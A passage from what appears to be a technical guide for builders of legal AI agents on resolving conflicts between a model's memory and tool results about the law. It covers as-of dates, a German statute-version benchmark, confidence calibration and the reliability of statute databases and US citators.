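An amendment often changes only one sentence of a provision. The German reform of August 2017 kept the general rule that a blood sample needs a judge's order, but added a sentence that lets the police order the sample themselves when they suspect certain traffic offences, such as drunk driving. "A blood sample needs a judge's order" and "the police can order a blood sample" can therefore both be correct, depending on the suspected offence. If a tool returns a summary such as "judge's order no longer needed", an agent that trusts it will give the wrong answer about a burglary suspect.

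Official notices can cause the same mistake on a larger scale. The FTC's February 2026 notice covers three rules that courts had struck down. The FTC removed the non-compete rule from the Code and withdrew a rule on car dealers' sales practices, whose start date it had postponed until the courts decided. For the Negative Option Rule, it only restored the earlier text, so a news item saying the FTC had "scrapped three rules" would be wrong about that one. The agent should compare the old and new wording and check whether the changes affect the user's question.

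### Published text and legal effect

A rule can also stand in an official code with no legal force at all. The non-compete rule did so for more than seventeen months:

- 7 May 2024: the FTC publishes the rule, with a start date of 4 September.
- 20 August 2024: the Texas court sets the rule aside and orders that it shall not take effect on that date or later.
- 5 September 2025: the FTC moves to drop its appeals and accepts the court's decision.
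- 12 February 2026: the FTC removes the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations.

CustomsMobile's *Non-Compete Clauses* (2024) is a web copy of the rule's last section. The site had last checked its regulations for updates on 8 February 2026, and the copy still read "This part is effective September 4, 2024", with no mention of the court order. It matched the official Code, which kept the rule for another four days. A model that recalled the court order and a database that returned the rule would both have been right, the model about the law and the database about the contents of the Code.

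Removing the text did not change anybody's rights. The FTC called it a "ministerial task" that brought the Code into line with the courts' decisions. Even after the removal, a database that takes legal status from the Code's dates could wrongly list the rule as having been in force from 4 September 2024 to 12 February 2026, and return it for a question about a contract signed in October 2024.

Reading the rule more closely would not reveal the problem, so the agent has to search for court decisions about it. The FTC's website may not be enough. The main text of its page on the rule describes a comprehensive ban and does not mention the court order. Many search tools pass only the main text to the model, so the agent may never see a warning banner at the top. Search terms also matter. The Texas judge "set aside" the rule and expressly declined to discuss "vacatur", a common American term for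 a court cancelling a regulation, while the FTC's notice uses "vacatur" and "vacated" for the same event. A search for "repealed" might find neither document.

### The German benchmark

Prior and colleagues tested how well models handle the as-of date and the version, using 312 questions on German statutes:

- 115 questions depend on an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the two models that had to answer them.
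- 113 questions depend on an older version of one provision.
- 84 questions depend on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website that lists the versions of federal provisions with their dates. They drew provisions at random from six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Building Code. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether a change affected substance, such as a right, deadline or amount, or was only editorial. For substantive changes, it wrote a model answer and a case with a date that made the intended version apply. For questions on several provisions, it first wrote a case under current law and then rewrote it with an earlier date.

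Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer checked all 697 questions that this produced and rejected more than half. In some of the rejected questions, the change was only editorial, or the old and new versions led to the same result. Others combined several questions in one or had legal errors in the model answer. Of the 312 they kept, 39 belong to pairs that cover the same amendment with different facts.

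The researchers ran five models in four settings. In one, the model had no tools. In another, it could choose to search the web. DeepSeek has no search tool of its own, so for that model a script always ran a Google search and put the results in the prompt. The last two settings used RAG with a date filter and differed only in how the system picked provisions.

### One question through the date filter

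Take the benchmark's case of the officer who ordered a blood sample on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge. With the date filter, the system handles it as follows:

1. A text pattern finds the date in the question, which becomes the as-of date t.
2. The filter keeps a version of a provision only if start ≤ t ≤ end, where start and end are the first and last day on which the version applied. The current section 81a starts on 24 August 2017, so the filter drops it and keeps the version before it.
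3. The model names the statute that governs the case, here the code of criminal procedure.
4. The system searches the remaining versions for the six passages most similar to the question. In the other variant, the model reads the statute's table of contents and picks the relevant sections.
5. The system puts the full text of those sections in the prompt, and the model answers that the order was unlawful.

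The prompt includes only the version of the law that governs the case, not the current one, so it contains no conflict between versions. The model may still remember the current rule from its training.

The filter works only if it gets the right date. In the Rostock case, a question about whether the court could use the test result would probably mention both the night of the test and the day of the decision. A text pattern can find both dates but can't determine which one governs. If the filter used the night of the test, it would remove the version that the court applied. A tenant who writes "my landlord rejected my email" gives no date, so the agent would have to ask. The filter also relies on the dates in its collection, so it would not have caught the non-compete rule.

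### Results after the cutoff

Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer against the reference answer for outcome, reasoning, legal basis and version. To check these grades, a legal expert independently graded 192 of the answers. The expert and Gemini agreed well on outcomes (an agreement score of 0.86 out of 1) and less well on whether an answer cited the right provisions (0.55). The table shows how often the models scored perfectly on the questions about recent amendments.

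| Model | Graded on | No tools | Web search | Date filter, similarity | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Outcome | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Version | 13.9% | 16.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 0.0% | 3.5% | 49.6% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Outcome | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Version | 5.2% | 55.7% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
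| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.0% | 17.4% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 46 of 115 questions without tools (40.00%) and on 96 with either kind of date-filtered retrieval (83.48%). The 40% overstates how much it knew, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, and guessing would get about half of those right. GPT-5.1 did worse than that, probably because the old rule gives the wrong result on the test questions. None of its answers got full marks for reasoning, and it never declined to answer.

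Even with the right version available, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. It made no significant difference whether the system picked provisions by similarity or by table of contents, and Prior and colleagues conclude that getting the right period matters more than the search method. They also removed the date filter for some of the questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but give no figures. The missing figures matter because this is the most direct test of the filter. The main comparison changes several things at once, since the models with the filter also had a clean collection of statutes to search.

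Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 a great deal and GPT-5.1 very little. GPT-5.1 may have searched less often, since searching was optional, but the paper does not report how often each model searched.

### Older law and the tilt of web search

For the questions on older law, the researchers used newer models, which would have known the current rule and had to set it aside. The table shows how often these models reached the right outcome.

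| Model | Provisions | No tools | Web search | Date filter, similarity | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Several | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26.2% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | One | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 44.2% |
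| DeepSeek v3.2 | Several | 27.4% | 29.8% | 39.3% | 45.2% |

Every model scored highest with date-filtered retrieval, though DeepSeek scored about 50% or less even with the right texts in its prompt. Web search again had mixed effects. It nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on single provisions but slightly lowered GPT-5.2's, even though GPT-5.2 applied the right version more often with search (45.1%) than without (34.5%).

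To look for recency bias, a preference for newer law when an older version governs, Prior and colleagues split these questions at 30 October 2014, halfway between their earliest and latest dates. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the later period. In the other settings, the gap was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that the bias came mainly from the search results rather than the models. The researchers think search engines favour fresh pages and so return the current version of a statute. They also cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which models that rank search results moved passages up when they carried a later, made-up date. The web may also have fewer pages about the law of 2008 than about the law of 2020. Either way, an agent asking about old facts should expect a web search to return today's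 law, and should check the date before treating the result as a contradiction.

Besides the age of the models, the benchmark's prompt limits how far these numbers apply elsewhere. Its instruction to answer only from the legal texts provided, and to decline if these were not enough, applied even in the setting without tools, where the models had no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions in that setting, so its score there probably understates what it knew. GPT-5.1 declined none, so its 40.00% does not have this problem.

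The questions are also easier to date than real ones, because a model wrote them with the date in the text. Every question involves an amendment that changes the answer, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would see a conflict where there is none.

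## How far to trust the model's trained knowledge

Suppose the agent has checked the date, the court and the version, and the database still contradicts the model. At least one of the two is wrong, and the agent has to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. That depends on how reliable the model's answer was when its training data ended and how likely the law is to have changed since. Most research covers the model's reliability, but the deciding question in the tenant's case is whether the law has changed, because the model's answer about section 574b was correct until the end of 2024.

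### Getting an answer the tool has not influenced

The builder should collect the model's answer before the tool's result enters the prompt. Models give up many correct answers after reading a false search result, so an answer collected afterwards mixes what the model learned in training with what it has just read. The software can get the earlier answer from a separate call to the same model, without tools or documents, and store it without showing it to the agent.

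The model should be asked for a date as well as a rule. If it answers only "Section 574b requires a signed letter," it appears to contradict the database. If it answers "Section 574b required a signed letter as of mid-2024, where my information ends," the agent can see that the law may have changed since then and knows which period to search for an amendment.

It also helps to ask the model the same question in two formats, open-ended and multiple choice. For example, the agent could ask what form a tenant's hardship objection must take, then ask again with a list of options: a signed letter, any text form such as email, no particular form, or none of these. If the two answers differ, the model has no settled answer, and the agent should give either one little weight. The format also affects how far a model's confidence can be trusted. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models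 became much better calibrated when the question came with wrong alternatives, while smaller ones still struggled.

Models often pick an answer from a list even when none of the options is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a data set built from US court opinions. Each item is an excerpt that cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick that case's holding, the point of law it decided, from five candidates. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 items, and added "none of these" as a sixth option to every item. When no holding was correct, six text-generating models still picked one between 37.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 85.6% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Still, when a model picks a listed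 holding over "none of these", that does not show that it knows the answer.

### Turning the answer into a number

One method is to sample several answers. The builder asks the same question ten times with some randomness switched on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread in one number:

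H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers call for a signed letter, H is 0. If seven do and three accept an email, H is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The method works with any model but multiplies the computation needed. It measures only consistency, so a model that learned the old rule thoroughly will repeat it in all ten answers and H will be 0.

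Another method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word. If the options have letters and the model must reply with one of them, the builder can divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. Raw values of 0.60, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01 add up to 0.85, so the first option gets 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%. This takes a single call, but it requires open weights or an API that returns the probabilities.

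Since September 2026, developers have also offered "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. Demir tested four of them. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, picked a holding in 30.1% of the items that had no correct one. It also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that did have one, while every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%. The four models' probabilities for "none of these" separated the two kinds of item with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. AUROC here is the probability that an item without a correct holding gets a higher "none of these" score than an item with one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

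The simplest way to judge how far to trust a model's answer is to ask the model how likely the answer is to be right, from 0 to 100%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more reliable than their underlying probabilities. Asking also works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

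### Calibration

These numbers mean little until the builder has compared them with how often the model is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level, the same share of its answers is correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The most common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The builder sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

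ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The table shows an invented test with 100 legal questions.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points | 6.0 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
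| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 12.5 points, or 0.125. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same groups. The builder can also use the table to correct the model's confidence, treating an answer given with 95% confidence as about 80% likely to be correct.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. The model in the table got 64 answers right, so if it had given every answer 64% confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but the agent could not have told a good answer from a bad one. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), researchers who want to use confidence to pick out risky answers usually judge it by measures such as AUROC. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (confidence −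 outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

ffrench-Constant (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so its stated confidence was worse than useless, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A builder therefore can't infer calibration from a model's general ability.

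### Confidence on legal questions

The most often quoted figures on legal errors come from models that are now several generations out of date. A 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, summarised in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), found that GPT-4 gave made-up or false answers to 58% of questions about US federal cases, and Llama 2 to 88%.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), commercial assistants reached a conclusion on each legal case and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The rate of wrong conclusions with high confidence was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI treated it as settled whether a 2018 Indian amendment applied retrospectively, and rated its confidence 10. It had missed that the court later withdrew an earlier ruling in the matter.

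A question's difficulty probably matters more than its subject in deciding how far to trust the model's confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If a builder corrects the model's confidence using only easy legal questions, the model would therefore still be overconfident on hard ones.

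A model's knowledge of statutes and its knowledge of cases also need separate tests. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the statutes and precedents that several older models had cited in their essay answers, and found false content in 66.9% of the mentions of precedents and 14.8% of the mentions of statutes. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors. The gap between precedents and statutes makes sense because a code section has one number and is quoted on thousands of pages, whereas most court decisions are rarely mentioned online.

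### How often leading models guess

A model that declined to answer whenever it didn't know would spare the agent much of this work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how close models come to this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that tests recall of facts in law, health, business and other fields without tools or documents (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, so 59% means that 59% of the responses that were not fully correct were wrong, not 59% of all its answers.

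In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's benchmark page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The page also gives a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If this is the number right minus the number wrong per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, 68, but its net score of 46 implies 22 wrong ones. On these figures, Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. If Carbon gives an answer in an agent, that is evidence the answer is right. With Fable 5.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the builder needs one of the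 other measures as well.

These percentages do not apply directly to law, because they cover all fields together and *AA-Omniscience* kept only questions that were hard for frontier models. A question about an ordinary section of the German Civil Code would usually be easier, unless the section has been amended since the model was trained.

### Right at the cutoff, wrong today

All these methods measure what the model learned. When asked about the tenant's email, a model whose training data ended in the summer of 2024 may well say ten times out of ten that a signed letter is required, give that option a probability near 1, and state 95% confidence. It may even be perfectly calibrated on questions about the law of 2023. The model would be working properly, but its answer would still be wrong for a tenant who objects in February 2025.

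The builder therefore has to add what the model can't know, the chance that the law has changed since:

P(right today) ≈ P(right at the cutoff) × (1 − r)^t

Here r is the share of comparable provisions that change in substance each year, and t is the number of years between the cutoff and the as-of date. For an as-of date before the cutoff, the second factor does not apply. The formula assumes that changes are spread evenly over time, and it ignores the rare case in which an amendment makes a wrong answer right. The table uses invented rates to apply the formula to an answer that had a 95% chance of being right at the cutoff.

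| Share of provisions that change each year | 18 months after the cutoff | Three years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 69% |
| 30% | 56% | 33% |

Two legal rules that the agent was equally confident about at its training cutoff can warrant very different confidence today if they come from different areas of law. These confidence levels apply before the agent consults a tool. If a database then reports an amendment, the agent has to combine that new evidence with its prior confidence when it decides which source to follow.

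### How often the law changes

For statutes, a builder can estimate r from an amendment record by listing the provisions of a code and the substantive changes to each over the past ten years, leaving out the many amendments that only correct a cross-reference or rename a ministry. The yearly average will hide some bunching. For example, the 2024 Bureaucracy Relief Act amended dozens of laws, most of them with effect from the same day.

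*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of US lower-court decisions. This was one reason the team, which was building a search tool for New Jersey's public defender's office, searched the office's own briefs rather than all case law. The 7.8% is a lifetime share, not a yearly rate. Since appeals usually follow within a few years, the risk that a model doesn't know about a reversal is highest for decisions made shortly before its training cutoff.

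Changes are rarer at the top of the legal system. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 236 pairs of cases in which a majority of the US Supreme Court expressly overruled one of its earlier decisions. Of the overruling decisions, 154 date from 1954 to 2025, or about two a year, compared with 65 from the previous 72 years. The list leaves out precedents that the Court narrowed or discredited without overruling them.

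Users ask about the precedents in the news, which are the most likely to be overruled, so r is larger than the overall rate of two a year out of many thousands would suggest. A model with a cutoff in early 2022 would have been wrong about *Roe v. Wade* a few months later, even though almost no Supreme Court precedent is overruled in a given year.

### What models make of an overruling

Zhang and colleagues used the 236 pairs to test whether models recognise an overruling. They supplied the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked three questions:

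- Which case did this decision overrule?
- Did this decision overrule that earlier case? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did the earlier case overrule this later one? (The answer was always no, because a court cannot overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.)

For the last two, the models could answer true, false or unknown.

| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
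|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The test measures reading more than recall, because the opinion was in the prompt. Still, these models often missed an overruling stated in the text, which is discouraging for anyone who would rely on a model's memory of whether a case is good law. The weakest models scored so low that a technical problem, such as an output format they couldn't handle, seems possible.

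GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the second question in different ways. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times and wrongly denied 55 overrulings. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly denied only 5. When the models gave a definite answer, Gemini was right 95% of the time and GPT-5 76%. The second question included no false claims to test whether a model simply agrees with everything, so these rates may overstate the accuracy of both.

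GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82.5% of the pairs from 1954 onwards but only 35.3% of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to archaic legal language. Another possible reason is that GPT-5 knew the famous modern overrulings from its training, in which case it read the cases less well than its average score suggests. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

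### Whether models allow for change

A careful reader trusts memory more for a birthplace than for a football player's current team. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as who holds an office, and a similar number that never change, such as a person's birthplace. A language model wrote a true paragraph and a plausible false one for each fact. Eight open-weight models answered questions about the facts with and without these paragraphs. All but one of the models had a knowledge cutoff before 2025.

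When given no paragraph, GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, got 57.0% of the stable facts right and 11.5% of the changed ones. Wallat and colleagues suspect that it got the changed facts right through lucky guesses and from changes announced before the cutoff. Announcements should help more in law, where a legislature usually publishes a rule before it takes effect. A model whose training data ran to the end of 2024 could have learned the new section 574b from the Gazette.

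A model that considered whether a fact could have changed would reject a false paragraph about a person's birthplace but accept a true one about their new team. The models mostly accepted both. When given a false paragraph about a stable fact, they gave the false answer in 57.8% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 94.0% (a small DeepSeek model) of cases. When given a true paragraph about a changed fact, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer in 63.7% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 83.2%, so the model that updated more readily was also misled more often.

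Wallat and colleagues then looked at the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In 79.0% of 1,000 cases with a false paragraph about a stable fact, GPT-OSS-120B considered whether the fact could change, but it used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5% of the cases. Qwen-3-8B, a smaller model, noticed a conflict in only 16.8% of cases, although the researchers had chosen them so that it knew half the answers. Another model judged the reasoning and agreed with human readers 94% of the time. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here the answers are consistent with it.

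Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports results from DynamicQA, a data set of facts that never change, facts that change over time, and facts that people dispute. Contradicting text shifted the models' answers least on the facts that change most, even though a new document is most likely to be right about those. A fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than how well known the fact was.

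The later experiments don't fully agree. In the tests of tampered web searches, models adopted false results more often for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change, and Wallat and colleagues also found that models accepted true text more readily for changed facts. DynamicQA measured the shift in the whole distribution of possible answers, while the others counted final answers. A fact that has changed several times may already have several answers in a model's training data, so one more document would shift the distribution less. The old and new versions of an amended statute could have the same effect. Either way, a builder can't count on the model to discount its own memory where the law changes quickly, and should take r from an amendment record.

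### The cutoff and today's date

The formula also needs t, but the model can't be certain when that period starts or ends. It has no clock, so unless the prompt or a tool supplies today's date, it can only infer the date from its training data, where the latest year may be 2024. If it takes that as the current year, it has no reason to think its knowledge of section 574b is out of date.

Wallat and colleagues tested the obvious remedy by adding two sentences to the prompt, one giving today's date and the other the model's cutoff. In another version, they also told the model to consider whether the answer changes over time.

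| Model | Prompt | Right answer on changed facts, true paragraph | False answer on stable facts, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Standard | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | With both dates | 63.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | With both dates and the instruction | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Standard | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | With both dates | 70.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | With both dates and the instruction | 74.5% | 57.5% |

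The dates helped these two models accept new facts but did not protect them from false ones. The four smaller reasoning models changed less, and one got slightly worse. The dates take only two sentences to add, so a builder should include them, but part of the gain comes from the models being more likely to follow the document.

The models also judged elapsed time poorly. When the researchers moved today's date and the dates in the paragraphs forward by one year, Qwen-3-8B referred to change slightly less often. It did so more often only when the shift was five or ten years. Dating the document didn't reliably help either. GPT-OSS-120B used the possibility of change to settle 28.1% of the conflicts over changed facts when the document had no date, 35.6% when the prompt dated it to 2023, and 20.2% when the prompt dated it to 2025, after the model's cutoff. Ordinary code compares two dates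 without error, so the software, not the model, should calculate t.

A developer's published cutoff is only a rough guide to when a model's legal knowledge ends. Coverage of a small jurisdiction may thin out much earlier than coverage of US federal law. A builder can measure the effective cutoff by asking the model, without tools, about amendments with known start dates and finding the month from which it mostly gives the old rule. If the result is a range, the earliest month is the safer choice. If 30% of provisions change each year, a rule has a 59% chance of being unchanged eighteen months after the cutoff. If the cutoff was really six months earlier than assumed, that chance falls to 49%.

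## How far to trust the reported status

A statute database has a cutoff too, even if its publisher does not state one, and it may not track some kinds of change at all. The status it reports can be out of date, belong to another version of the provision, or leave out a court decision that limits the text. The likely errors depend on how the tool determines a provision's status.

| Tool | Where the status comes from | Typical errors |
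|---|---|---|
| Official database of statutes or regulations | Staff enter each published amendment | Late entries; no record of court decisions |
| Consolidated text | Editors or software merge the amendments into one text | Merging mistakes; only the current version |
| Citator | Editors or models read later decisions and label them | Missed decisions; wrong labels |
| Commercial AI research tool | A language model reads documents from a publisher's database | Overruled cases presented as good law |
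| Open web search | Ranking software selects pages | Old guides; today's version for a question about the past |

### Official and consolidated texts

When a legislature amends a statute, it usually enacts only the change. An editor then merges the change into the old wording to produce the consolidated text that a database shows.

Publishers are open about the legal standing of the texts they provide. The EU's EUR-Lex database heads its consolidated texts with a notice that they serve "purely as a documentation tool" and have no legal effect. The US government describes the content of its continuously updated online Code of Federal Regulations as "authoritative but unofficial". Even the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes, is conclusive only for the titles that Congress has enacted as law. For the other titles, the original acts prevail if the wording differs.

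These notices establish which text prevails in a dispute, but not how often the texts differ. A notice about missing amendments is more useful to an agent. The British site legislation.gov.uk puts one on many acts, warning of changes its editors have not yet made to the text. If the search tool returns only the body of the act, the agent gets the old wording without the warning.

Software can also merge amendments into statutes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models did this. Their output matched the correct text exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. A mismatch may be a misplaced comma or a lost exception, so these figures don't show how often the legal meaning changed. But an agent that builds its own current text from an old statute and a list of amendments should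 expect mistakes.

Even an accurate consolidated text shows only what the legislature or agency wrote, so the American non-compete rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after a court had set it aside.

### A duty that came and went

Some rules change too fast for editors to keep up. The US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report, but then the courts intervened.

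| Date | Event | Did an existing US company have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | A federal trial court in Texas blocks the law nationwide | No |
| 23 December 2024 | An appeals court panel suspends that order, and FinCEN moves the deadline to 13 January | Yes |
| 26 December 2024 | Another panel of the same court restores the block | No |
| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas judge suspends the reporting rule in a separate case | No |
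| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the first block | No, because the second order still stands |
| 18 February 2025 | The second judge suspends that order, and FinCEN sets a deadline of 21 March | Yes |
| 26 March 2025 | A new FinCEN rule exempts US companies | No |

A database that updated on 24 December and again a week later would have shown the deadline as still in force for five days after the court removed it. As with the non-compete rule, the court orders did not change the regulation's wording.

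The entry for 23 January is harder for an agent, because a search could return an accurate, up-to-date report that the Supreme Court had lifted the block. A company that relied on that report would still have been wrong about its duty, so the agent would have had to look for other orders against the same rule. In early March, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against US companies. The rule was then in force but without consequences for them, and a tool that returns only "in force" or "not in force" cannot express that.

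FinCEN posted alerts about the litigation on its reporting page, so its site was a good place to check the rule's status, unlike the FTC's page on non-competes.

### Citators

Traditional citators rely on editors who read new decisions and record how each one treats earlier cases. A later court may overrule a case, criticise it, or distinguish it by finding the facts too different for the earlier ruling to apply. Coloured flags summarise this treatment. The main American citators are Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters' Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg Law).

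Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, tested all three citators in 2018. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), he started with 73 published decisions from January 1984 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He then collected every later decision that at least one citator had labelled as treating one of them negatively, which gave 357 citing relationships. He read the opinions and compared his own assessment with the labels.

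All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, and agreed on the kind of negative treatment in 40. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A failure is a negative treatment that the citator missed, labelled as neutral or positive, or marked as negative with the wrong description.

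Some of the errors were serious. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?*, a law librarian's review of the study, reports that every citator mislabelled at least one of these overrulings, and one mislabelled three. Such a mistake can spread, because editors may rely on the wrong label when they classify later decisions.

Hellyer's study doesn't show that a third of all Shepard's labels are false, because it covered only relationships that at least one citator had marked as negative. It left out the much larger number of neutral and positive citations, where errors are probably rarer, and it could not count negative treatments that all three citators had missed. The 73 decisions also came from one court in one month. An error about one relationship need not make the flag on a case wrong, since another decision may have triggered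 the right flag.

Most of the labels also weren't about validity. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused 239 of Hellyer's relationships. The later court had merely limited or distinguished the earlier case in 156 of them, and a court had invalidated it in only 30. Those 30 matter most to an agent checking whether a precedent is still binding.

Citators seem to do much better when courts state their disapproval plainly. A New Jersey law librarian searched for "we disapprove" and found 30 cases that a later court had at least partly disapproved. NJLLA's *Three citators* reports that Shepard's flagged 29 of them and labeled the other only "cited by". This result is no more representative than Hellyer's, because the search picked out the easiest kind of negative treatment to detect.

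### Tests since 2018

Articles from September 2026 still rely on Hellyer's study and a 2013 study by Susan Nevelow Mart, another law librarian, so it seems that no independent researcher has repeated the work on a similar scale. Mart compared what KeyCite and Shepard's returned for 90 cases and found an overlap of about a third. She was studying how relevant the results were, not whether the cases were good law.

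The recent comparisons come from companies with a product to sell. A product manager at Filevine, which launched its own citator in September 2026, counted the reported opinions that treated one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, negatively. Westlaw had 28 and Lexis had 13, with an overlap of about 41%, Legal Tech Monitor reports. That would fit 12 shared opinions out of 29, with only one in Lexis that Westlaw lacked. Lexis may have missed cases, or Westlaw may have labelled opinions as negative too readily, and the counts aren't enough to tell which.

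In June 2026, LexisNexis ran the largest of these comparisons, *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026). It searched for "admissibility of evidence" and compared the flags on the first 1,000 cases that both services held. Shepard's attached some indicator to 98.7% of them, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. Most of the extra indicators were blue or green, for cases that later courts had analysed or followed. The two services marked nearly the same share as no longer good law, 2.6% for Shepard's and 2.4% for KeyCite.

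The comparison measures how often each service displays a flag, not whether the flag is right. It also doesn't show whether the 24 cases with a red KeyCite flag are among the 26 with a red Shepard's flag. The 77.3% is the useful figure for someone building an agent, because a case without a KeyCite flag is the normal result, and it looks the same whether no court has treated the case badly or the editors missed a decision that did.

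### Language models as citators

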